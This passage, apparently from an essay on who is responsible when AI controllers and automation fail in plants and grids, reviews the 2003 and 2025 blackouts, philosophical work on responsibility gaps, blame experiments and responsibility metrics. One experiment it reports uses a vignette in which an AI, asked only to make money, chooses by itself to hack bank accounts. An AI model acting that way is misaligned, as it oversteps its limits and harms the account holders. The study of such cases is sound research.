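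NERC also found seven violations of its standards. Two were failures by FirstEnergy's operating staff to return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes and to warn neighbouring utilities. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that cutting off some customers around Cleveland could have prevented the wider blackout. The task force held that operators must run "the system they have in front of them", whatever its condition. But it listed the operators' failures to act separately from the other causes, as results of those causes, because the operators had too little information to see that they needed to act. FirstEnergy had also failed to train them adequately for emergencies.

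The organizations overseeing the grid also had problems. MISO learned of the 15:05 failure only that evening, when its staff reviewed a log. Some of the data it used to monitor the grid was out of date, and it lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the relevant agreement. NERC could not enforce its own standards, and the first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make them mandatory.

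The task force's definition of a cause influenced these conclusions. It linked causes to the organisations whose duty was to anticipate problems and prepare for them, which combines causal responsibility with role responsibility. This definition is useful for deciding what to fix, but because a program or a tree has no duties, it makes investigators likely to name organisations as the cause.

The method should still have allowed questions about GE Harris, which made the software, but none of the four groups mentions the company. Investigators had reasons to focus on FirstEnergy: the alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, and FirstEnergy was running an old version that it had already decided to replace. Investigators will find it much harder to leave out a supplier that keeps retraining an AI controller after installing it.

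Elish's account fits the blackout less well than it fits Longford. Investigators placed most of the responsibility on FirstEnergy rather than on its operators, who were nearest to the failure and had limited control. The investigators' list of causes did not criticize the software's maker, which is close to what Elish would predict. Lawsuits over the blackout raised the separate question of who had to pay.

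### The Iberian blackout, 2025

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, generators in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. About 90 seconds later, mainland Spain and Portugal had lost all power. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

The main problem was high voltage. Generators and other equipment help control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Supplying it tends to raise the voltage, and absorbing it tends to lower it. Automatic regulators do part of this job, while control-room operators decide which equipment to connect and what targets to set. If the voltage rises too far, protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage. Any that were absorbing reactive power then stop doing so, which pushes the voltage up further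 and can disconnect more generators.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel, with leaders from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel's final report found many interacting causes, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how voltage was regulated, and generators in Spain that rapidly cut their output or disconnected (summarised in ENTSO-E, 2026). The grid's inability to control excessive voltage was a "key" factor (quoted in The Citizen, *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout*, 2026).

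Once the generators began to disconnect, operators had almost no time to find the cause and respond. If people could have prevented the blackout, they probably had to act earlier, by preparing more voltage control, choosing different settings or handling the oscillations differently. Most of the human decisions came before the final 90 seconds. The panel examined those earlier responses too, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

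Digital Substation summarizes the panel's conclusion as a systemic failure of voltage management, "not a technology problem". Management and technology problems are hard to separate, because a voltage regulator may work exactly as its owner set it and still give the grid too little support. In that case, the fault lies with whoever chose or approved the setting.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the companies that own the power stations blamed each other. Red Eléctrica said that conventional power stations had not controlled voltage as the rules required. The companies said that Red Eléctrica had not scheduled enough stations that could control it. The Spanish government's own inquiry, in June 2025, found fault on both sides. Both claims can be true, because a grid can have too few stations assigned to control voltage, and those stations can also do less than they should.

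ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for journalists, describes the European panel's purpose as technical analysis of the root causes, transparency and learning. Unlike a court, the panel could therefore identify a gap in voltage control without deciding which company should be held responsible for it.

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the root causes. Its experts considered them easy to carry out because the necessary technology already exists, PV Tech reported in *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That weakens any suggestion that a "perfect storm" was simply bad luck, but it doesn't prove that anyone was negligent, because the need for these measures may have become clear only after the blackout.

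The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", which Elish also discusses, fits this dispute better than the moral crumple zone, which explains little about large organisations accusing each other. The problem is that so many people contribute to a failure that it becomes hard to see what any one of them should answer for. It took an inquiry to clear an operator at Longford of blame, whereas in Spain the grid operator and the generating companies could each point to something the other had done.

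## When is it fair to hold an operator responsible?

On the usual philosophical view, a person deserves blame for harm only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. The standard names for these requirements are the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge) condition (Kiener, 2025). The supervisors at Longford had some control, since nothing forced them to send hot oil back towards the cold heat exchangers, but they lacked the knowledge. The Royal Commission cleared them, mainly because Esso had never taught them how dangerous the cold was.

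Control and knowledge, the two conditions for responsibility, both come in degrees. An operator with ten minutes to act has more control than one with ten seconds. People also usually count an operator as knowing enough if the operator could easily have found out, because otherwise operators could escape blame by never looking at the screen.

### Following the AI, ignoring it and never noticing

If the drain valve of a column opens too far, a pump runs dry and somebody is hurt, how much the operator is to blame depends on why they let it happen.

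One operator approved the move because the software recommended it, and had control if there was time to refuse. But blame is hard to justify if every instrument reading was consistent with the recommendation and the software's last 200 recommendations had been sound, because the operator then had no reason to refuse. A separate gauge showing the level falling would have been a reason to check. Automation bias makes people less likely to check, and an owner who asks one person to approve 200 recommendations a shift can foresee that and so shares the blame.

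Another operator dismissed a warning from the software that the column was emptying. A fair judgement has to rest on what the operator knew at the time, even though the dismissal looks worse because the warning turned out to be right. If nine in ten of the software's warnings had been false, dismissing this one may have been reasonable after a look at the gauge, but it was unreasonable without one. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 are harder to judge, because the phone calls they received gave them enough information to start asking questions but perhaps not enough to see how bad things were.

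A third operator never saw the valve move, and so had neither knowledge of it nor any real control at that moment. Any blame has to rest on something earlier, such as choosing to watch a film instead of the plant. An operator who was busy with alarms from another unit made no such choice, nor did one whose attention drifted during a quiet night, as even a motivated person's will. If the screen did not show the move at all, the people to question are its designers.

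### Matthias's responsibility gap

When the operator has a good excuse, people naturally look to hold the machine's makers responsible instead. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that if the machine learns, the makers may have a good excuse too.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who starts it accepts responsibility for using it as described. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. People are responsible only for what they can control, and sometimes nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio during a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

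He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross. It falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the fatal decision came from what the vehicle had learned on Mars.

Matthias thinks such cases will become common, partly because he doubts that society will give up the machines involved. A program that keeps learning while in use has to try things out, so it will make mistakes that its makers cannot remove beforehand. Its behaviour also depends increasingly on its surroundings rather than on its makers. People cannot supervise it if it has better information than they do or works too fast for them. One of his examples is the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. It would therefore be unjust to blame a person for what these machines do, yet there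 is nobody else to blame.

This argument is strongest for a controller that keeps learning while it runs the plant. The controller at Yokkaichi instead did its trial and error on a simulator. An owner can also limit any controller to an operating envelope, so that people know the range of its moves even if they cannot predict each one. Matthias partly answers this by pointing out that good average performance doesn't rule out a particular error. But blame seldom depends on foreseeing the exact event. Someone who spills oil on a staircase and leaves it there can be blamed for a fall without having known who would slip.

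Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer of lifts that learn might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. A similar point applies to a plant. Even if nobody could have predicted the valve movement, somebody decided to install the controller and chose how long to test it and how wide to make its envelope.

### Is there really a gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects the claim that AI creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it, since both groups assume it exists.

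In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for something an autonomous system does, because the system is autonomous. He imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame because she was careless. So a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. But people who take proper care are usually blameless with ordinary machines as well. Königs therefore asks what conduct would deserve blame with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one, and he finds that those who believe in the gap have not answered this question.

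In process control, an engineer who installs a conventional controller can calculate how it will respond to a failed sensor, and would be careless not to. With a neural network, the engineer can test many sensor failures but not every combination of them. Failing to foresee a particular response may therefore be excusable, although it would not be with a conventional controller. If so, there is a responsibility gap in Königs's sense, but a small one, because the engineer or the owner may still be to blame for using a controller that nobody could check well enough.

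Königs also argues that any responsibility gaps that do occur need not worry us much. He answers the common fear that they would encourage harmful behaviour by arguing that carelessness still deserves blame, so people keep a reason to be careful. He also separates blame from the moral duty to compensate, so an injured worker could have a claim to compensation even if nobody had done wrong. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues instead that some gaps are welcome.

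Kiener thinks harm caused by AI tends to involve too many responsible people, not too few, as is usually feared. He calls this responsibility abundance, and it describes many plant accidents better than the usual worry does.

### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that both sides have treated several problems as one. Matthias described only the lack of anyone who deserves blame. Three other kinds of responsibility can also be missing, and the examples below apply all four to a control room.

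| Gap | What is missing | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable leak that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | An operator cannot tell the next shift why the column is running so low |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to the public | A state-owned utility cannot say why its software cut off one district and not another |
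| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Engineers look only at how much steam the controller saves |

Machine learning makes some of these gaps worse, but large organisations already had them because of the problem of many hands. The four gaps also need different remedies. Software that explains its outputs might help the operator at the shift change, but it would not necessarily make anyone blameworthy for the leak, because experts may be able to explain a system's behaviour only after the event and long study. Blame also does not always require an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be to blame for what it does, even if nobody can explain why.

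Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a comparison by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone, because a profession may judge its own members too kindly. Following the comparison, an inquiry could at least check what other owners do before they let a learned controller move a valve, but this will be of limited use while so few owners have let one do so.

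### Meaningful human control

An owner can try to prevent these gaps in how it designs and staffs the plant. One proposal is to keep AI under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it.

Tracking requires the system to adjust its behaviour to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that person must understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and be able to fulfil that role.

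Neither condition requires the operator to work the controls by hand. The "system" includes people and rules as well as the machine, so the AI need not understand human reasons if an operator can act on them. A machine may even run unsupervised if its surroundings are simple enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in its own lane with signs it can read. A controller that makes small adjustments during steady production might qualify for the same reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more doubtful about systems that can reprogram themselves.

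The hypothetical distillation unit described earlier, where an AI controller sets the steam and drain valves, illustrates these conditions. Suppose a maintenance crew is working beside the drain line one night. Everyone would want a larger safety margin, but the controller has no input for the crew's presence. If the work permit reaches the control room and the procedure requires the operator to take over the valve, the plant as a whole still tracks the relevant reason, which is the crew's safety. If the permit stays in the maintenance office, the controller keeps saving steam as if nobody were there. In that case the AI has worked as intended and the operator has done nothing wrong, but the owner has failed to ensure that information about the crew reaches either of them.

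Tracking is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The owner wants to save steam, the operator wants a stable column, and the neighbours want no leaks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend mapping everyone involved and what they want from the system. A map would show the conflict, but somebody would still have to decide whose reasons come first.

The same unit could easily fail the tracing condition. The vendor's developer knows how the controller learned but has never seen the column. The process engineer knows the column but not what changed when the vendor last retrained the controller. The operator can switch the controller off but doesn't know when it tends to go wrong. All three are competent, and each could honestly refer an inquiry to one of the others. The owner could fix this by giving the process engineer the test results, the training to understand them and the authority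 to refuse a new version.

An operator's signature accepting responsibility would not by itself make it fair to hold them responsible. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. Such a declaration might create a duty to answer questions or to pay, but it could not give an operator the time or knowledge to prevent an accident. An owner who makes the operator on shift sign for the controller, and changes nothing else, has only chosen in advance who will be the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

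Tracing requires at least one responsible human anywhere in the chain, so it can be satisfied even when the operator is not to blame for an accident. It is fair to blame the operator if they had the time, authority and means to do something better, and either knew enough about the controller and the plant to doubt what the controller was doing or would have known with ordinary care. If the owner deprived the operator of that knowledge or time, most of the blame moves to the owner.

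### Do people excuse someone who could not react in time?

Experiments suggest that ordinary people often don't apply the control condition in this way. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 238 licensed drivers, after excluding 12 who failed attention checks. Each read one of five short stories about a driver, Robyn, whose car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time. The car meets a situation it can't handle and signals Robyn to take over at once, but Robyn fails to and the car crashes. In one story, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the other four, Robyn had been distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choosing to use the car's entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

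Participants rated the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer from 0 to 100. They held Robyn most responsible, with the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower in the researchers' statistical model. Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take control. But those who thought Robyn was less able to avoid the crash did not assign Robyn less responsibility, or the manufacturer more. Participants also blamed Robyn about as much for a wandering mind as for deliberately choosing to read the news.

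Blaming a driver who reads the news while supervising a car is defensible, because the driver has caused their own inability to react, much like an operator who watches a film. Blaming a driver whose mind wanders is harder to defend, because long supervision itself makes minds wander. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on this effect, and most participants had little or no experience of such cars, so better-informed people might judge differently.

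Many participants argued that Robyn chose to buy or use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. That argument is much weaker for an operator, who usually has no say in whether the owner installs an AI controller. But operators are paid to watch the process, and people may expect more of professionals.

### Working with an AI instead of a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about a two-member team that handles bank loans. The team makes a harmful mistake, and participants aren't told which member caused it. In some versions both members are human, and in others one is an AI. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for themselves or a named employee and less for the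 partner.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Partner is an AI | Partner is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial details | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | An employee | 64 | 55 |
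| 4 | (same study) | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 56 | 45 |

In all six comparisons, participants assigned the human between 7 and about 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when that meant taking more responsibility themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, because people see an AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question it. In the second study, an AI partner raised the human's share by 12 points on average, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of those points. Participants' views of how much of a mind the partner had did not explain the effect.

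Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split of the blame as the right answer, since the story gave no reason to suspect either team member. That is doubtful, because if an AI cannot deserve blame at all, as Porter and colleagues argue, half is too much for the AI. The human should not necessarily get the rest. In a real bank, some of the blame might belong to the vendor or to the manager who set up the team, but the slider did not include them.

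After a plant accident, an operator who says "I should have caught it" may be reporting a real lapse, or may simply feel more responsible because the other party was a machine rather than a person. Investigators would need to check the statement against how much time and information the operator had.

### Who chose the harmful act

Involving an AI does not always shift blame towards humans. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants on a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could assign heavy blame to every party.

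When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI had chosen hacking by itself, the AI scored 78 for blame and the user 45. A second experiment confirmed this and added a version in which the user ordered the hacking, where the user scored 87 and the AI 47. It made little difference whether the AI had chosen only the method or the goal as well.

Most AI controllers in plants resemble the AI that was given a harmless goal. The operator or owner asks the controller to keep the level steady and use little steam, and the controller chooses the valve positions. Based on these results, people might blame the controller more than the operator. But the operator also has a duty to watch, which the user in the basic story did not have.

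Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI ordered the hacking and a human carried it out. The human scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 57. An operator who types in a setting that the AI recommended might also take most of the blame, though perhaps less than the hacker, because hacking a bank is obviously wrong and opening a valve usually isn't.

In another experiment, they added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway. Participants rated the company's blame at about 78. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, most clearly when the AI had chosen the method, but hardly affected the AI's. So participants in other studies may have blamed drivers and loan officers partly because of how the story presented the other parties they could blame, although Beckers and colleagues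 included the manufacturer and participants still blamed Robyn.

The description of the AI also affected how much people blamed the user. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done exactly the same thing. A newspaper that writes "the AI" and an engineer who lists an optimiser, a controller and a sensor program could therefore leave readers with different opinions of the same operator.

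### Mixed results, and what they mean for plants

Earlier findings are also mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars and everyday collaboration in which people held the machine more responsible than the human. They also cite a healthcare study that found little difference and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision. The scenarios in these studies differ in who made the mistake, who was supposed to be watching and whether anyone could intervene, so the results need not contradict each other.

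Whether the human could intervene seems especially important. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted blame to the car or its maker when the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or switch to override it. When the driver had a way to override it, as in their own experiment, people mostly blamed the driver. Participants appear to pay more attention to whether a control exists than to whether anyone could use it in time.

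Professionals may judge their own role in a similar way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed, given that the crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For emergency driving, 19 still chose the crew. One respondent said they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on. The sample is small, but these staff are more like control-room operators than an online panel is, because they have professional duties and a strong sense of them.

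None of these experiments involved a chemical plant or a power grid. Participants read a few sentences about an invented event, and nothing depended on their answers. In a real plant, an operator has colleagues, written procedures and a process that may take hours to go wrong, and investigators may spend months finding out what the operator could see. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a careful inquiry would conclude. They are probably a better guide to people's judgments in the first days after an accident, when the public also has only a few sentences to go on and managers are deciding what to tell the press.

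Owners also have a reason to be careful with stop buttons. If people blame whoever had a way to override the machine, they will blame the operator even when there was no time to press the button. An owner who installs one should test on a simulator how often ordinary staff on an ordinary night shift press it in time.

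## Can an operator's share of an outcome be calculated?

Participants in the blame experiments rated responsibility by intuition, but some researchers have tried to calculate it. Douer and Meyer calculate how much of the operator's behaviour over many decisions the machine's output already explains. Others work out what would have happened in a single event if the operator or the machine had acted differently. Most of these measures concern causal responsibility, so an operator with a high score may still deserve no blame.

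### Uncertainty as a measure of contribution

Douer and Meyer score an operator's share of a decision from 0 to 1, based on how well a program's recommendation predicts the operator's choice. Suppose a program recommends opening or closing a drain valve, and an operator makes the final decision. The operator scores 0 if the recommendation alone always predicts the choice, because the operator then adds nothing to the decision. The score is 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict the choice, because the decision is then entirely the operator's.

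The score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. Its outcome is less uncertain than a fair coin's because anyone who bets on heads will usually be right.

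The operator's score is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the operator's action, Y is the machine's output, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The top of the fraction also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. (Two later papers from the same group misprint this as H(X,Y) − H(X).)

Suppose the program recommends opening the valve half the time and closing it half the time, and the operator goes against 10 percent of the recommendations of each kind. The operator then also opens the valve half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the action with 90 percent confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the operator's score is 0.47. If the operator goes against 1 percent of the recommendations, the score is 0.08.

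This operator scored 0.47 but changed one decision in ten. If a report called the operator "47 percent responsible", readers could easily think the operator's share was close to half.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how the operator's score should change with the relative abilities of the operator and the machine, using the example of a weapon system that identifies targets. A rational operator relies more on a machine that is better at telling targets from other objects. The operator's score fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good at this as the operator, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. The operator made the final decision on every target in all these cases.

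### A false alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a tank runs empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent so it can take fresh milk. Sometimes a short circuit makes the sensor report that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts turning out a green product. An operator who suspects a false alert can climb a ladder and look into the tank, which takes about 15 minutes.

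Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day on average. Over a month of 27 working days, the 30 tanks produce 3,888 correct alerts and about one false alert, so an alert is right about 99.975 percent of the time. The operators estimated that without the sensor they could tell whether a tank was empty 90 percent of the time, mainly by remembering when they had last filled it. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and checking one that is empty costs 750 shekels in lost production.

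An operator's doubts are not a good reason to check an alert, because they are rarely right. Out of a million alerts, 999,750 are correct and 250 are false. The operator wrongly doubts 10 percent of the correct alerts, which is 99,975, and rightly doubts 90 percent of the false ones, which is 225. Of the operator's 100,200 doubts, therefore, only 225 are right, or about 0.22 percent.

| What the operator thinks | Expected cost of flushing | Expected cost of checking |
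|---|---|---|
| The tank is empty | 0.14 shekels | 750 shekels |
| The tank still holds milk | 11 shekels | 748 shekels |

Flushing is much cheaper in both cases, so the best policy is always to obey the alert. Checking would be worthwhile only if the chance that the tank held milk were above 750 / (750 + 5,040), or about 13 percent. A doubt would raise the chance that high only if the operator's memory were right about 99.8 percent of the time. An operator who checked at every doubt would make about 390 needless trips a month, at a cost of roughly 290,000 shekels, and would save about 4,500 shekels' worth of milk and detergent.

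Under the best policy, the operator flushes the tank after every alert and otherwise leaves it alone. Anyone who knows whether there was an alert can therefore predict what the operator will do, so H(X|Y) and the operator's score are both zero.

Douer and colleagues then gave written scenarios to five people at the dairy, each with a different job, and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. The table summarises their answers.

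| Scenario | Operator | Shift supervisor | Quality manager | Finance chief | Production worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a busy morning, the operator obeys a false alert at once and ruins a full tank (10,000 shekels) | Low | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| A tired operator obeys a false alert for a tank that staff filled some hours earlier (2,000 shekels) | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
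| The operator doubts a correct alert and checks the tank (750 shekels) | Low | Responsible | Low | Responsible | Responsible |

Douer and colleagues conclude that managers may hold operators responsible for losses even when the operators were right to trust the machine. They compare this to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. The researchers acknowledge that the answers are only anecdotes, since there was one person for each job. The raters also had different interests, because the operator was judging their own job and the production worker would have had to help clean up.

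The supervisor's answer to the busy-morning scenario is also more reasonable than a score of zero suggests. In that scenario, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew this had much better evidence than the average operator's memory, and probably should have checked. The operator may not have known, but the supervisor argued that they could have called to ask. The calculation doesn't allow for such a call. It shows that obeying is the best policy across thousands of alerts, but obeying may still have been wrong for this one.

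### Tests with students

In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, students worked as quality inspectors in a simulated factory. They judged whether each item was defective from the length of a rectangle. A light showed red if a machine classified the item as defective and green if it did not. The task was harder for some students because the lengths of good and defective items overlapped more. Working alone, a student could at best be right about 69 percent of the time on the hard task and 87 percent on the easier one. The machines had the same two levels of accuracy.

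The researchers predicted each group's score by assuming the students would make the best use of the light. They then calculated the actual score from the students' decisions. The first experiment had 60 participants.

| Best accuracy alone | Machine's accuracy | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

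The predictions put the four groups in the right order, but the one for students with the hard task and the accurate machine was far too low. These students should have followed the light nearly every time, but they relied too much on their own judgement and did worse than the machine would have done alone. Their score of 46 percent therefore partly reflects the good advice they rejected.

A second experiment, with 30 students, tested what happens when a machine's designers worry much more about missed faults than its users do. All the students did the hard task. With the accurate machine from before, the predicted score was 12 percent and the measured score 43 percent, again far apart. The other machine was equally good at telling the items apart but gave a red light far more readily. It flagged nearly all the defective items but also 65 percent of the good ones, so a red light was right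 only about half the time. The students had to rely more on their own judgement, and their measured score rose to 85 percent, against a predicted 73 percent. Overcautious alarms in a control room could similarly leave more of the decision to the operator without making the operator better at it.

Students' ratings of their own contribution were close to their measured scores, but depended most on how good they thought the machine was. They rated another person in the same position about as responsible as themselves, so the gap between the dairy operator and the managers did not appear here.

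### What the entropy score leaves out

The score treats any unpredictable behaviour as a contribution, including random error. An operator who tossed a fair coin for every decision would score 1. In the drain-valve example, an expert who corrected the one recommendation in ten that was wrong would score 0.47, and so would a careless operator who pressed the wrong button at random one time in ten. An operator who always did the opposite of what the program recommended would score 0, because the recommendation would still predict every action.

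A rare but vital veto also adds very little to the score, because entropy depends on how often events happen, not on how much harm they do. An operator who rejects one recommendation in 10,000 scores about 0.0015, even if that veto prevents an explosion. The score also depends on how varied the machine's output is. If the program only ever recommended carrying on, its output would not help predict the veto, and the same operator would score 1.

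The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer found that for some systems, an operator who must approve each action gets the same score as one who can only stop it, and concluded that the difference between the two is sometimes smaller than people think. Equal scores are a poor fit for a plant, where an operator may not have time to stop a bad action. The model also assumes that the operator and the machine behave in a statistically stable way, so an owner who retrains an AI controller would have to collect new data and recalculate the score.

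Finally, the score is an average and can't show what an operator contributed to one particular accident. Douer and Meyer chose an average because they wanted to help people design systems, and it is more useful for that. If the predicted score is near zero, the operator's approval would be a formality. The owner could automate the approval or give the operator independent information, such as a second level sensor on each tank. If the owner does neither, it is hard to see why the operator should answer for the machine's mistakes.

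### Counting the changes needed

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposed a measure of how close an operator's choice came to deciding the outcome of a single event. The measure uses a structural causal model, a list of variables with an equation for each showing how it depends on the others. Changing the variable for the operator's action and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened if the operator had acted differently.

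A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one person's vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6. Anyone whose action was not a cause of the outcome scores 0.

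Suppose a plant has an emergency shutdown with two keys, one for the operator and one for an AI controller. Engineers could require both keys or let either one trigger the shutdown.

| Keys needed | What happened | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither turned a key, and the plant was damaged | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | Only the AI turned its key, and the plant was damaged | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Both turned their keys, and the plant shut down needlessly | 1 | 1 |
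| Either | Neither turned a key, and the plant was damaged | 1 | 1 |
| Either | Both turned their keys at once, and the plant shut down needlessly | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the top row, the operator could not have saved the plant alone because the AI would also have had to turn its key, so N is 1 and the operator scores 1/2. In the fourth row, either could have saved the plant alone, so both score 1.

These numbers are not shares, because they can add up to 2. They also fall when more people have to act together. If a shutdown needs five keys and nobody turns a key, each keyholder scores 1/5. An owner could therefore lower everyone's score by requiring more keys, although this would make the plant more dangerous.

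The result also depends on what the modeller includes. Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, which breaks when Suzy's rock hits it first. A model that includes only the throws counts both of them as causes. A better model that includes which rock hit the bottle gives Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0. Similarly, either of two keys might be enough to shut down the plant, and the operator's key might do so a second before the AI turns its own. The AI then gets 1/2 if the model omits the timing and 0 if it includes it, so an investigator needs accurate clocks to apply the formula correctly.

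These calculations leave out what the operator knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose the shutdown needs both keys and the operator has seen the AI turn its own. An operator who then doesn't turn the second key has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the plant is in danger. If it isn't, there will be no damage and the degree is 0. An operator who thinks the chance of danger is 2 percent therefore has a degree of blame of 0.02. If the instruments should have made it clear that the chance was 90 percent, an inquiry could use that figure instead and get 0.9.

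The formula doesn't determine which figure to use, so the inquiry has to choose, and that choice affects the result here far more than the arithmetic does. Chockler and Halpern note that what a person should have known may matter more in law. They leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which they consider necessary for moral judgements.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause. In the earlier example of the false overflow alarm, the refinement could give more weight to the manager's delay in retraining than to the operator's opening of the drain, because only the delay departed from normal practice.

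### Comparing the system with a human working alone

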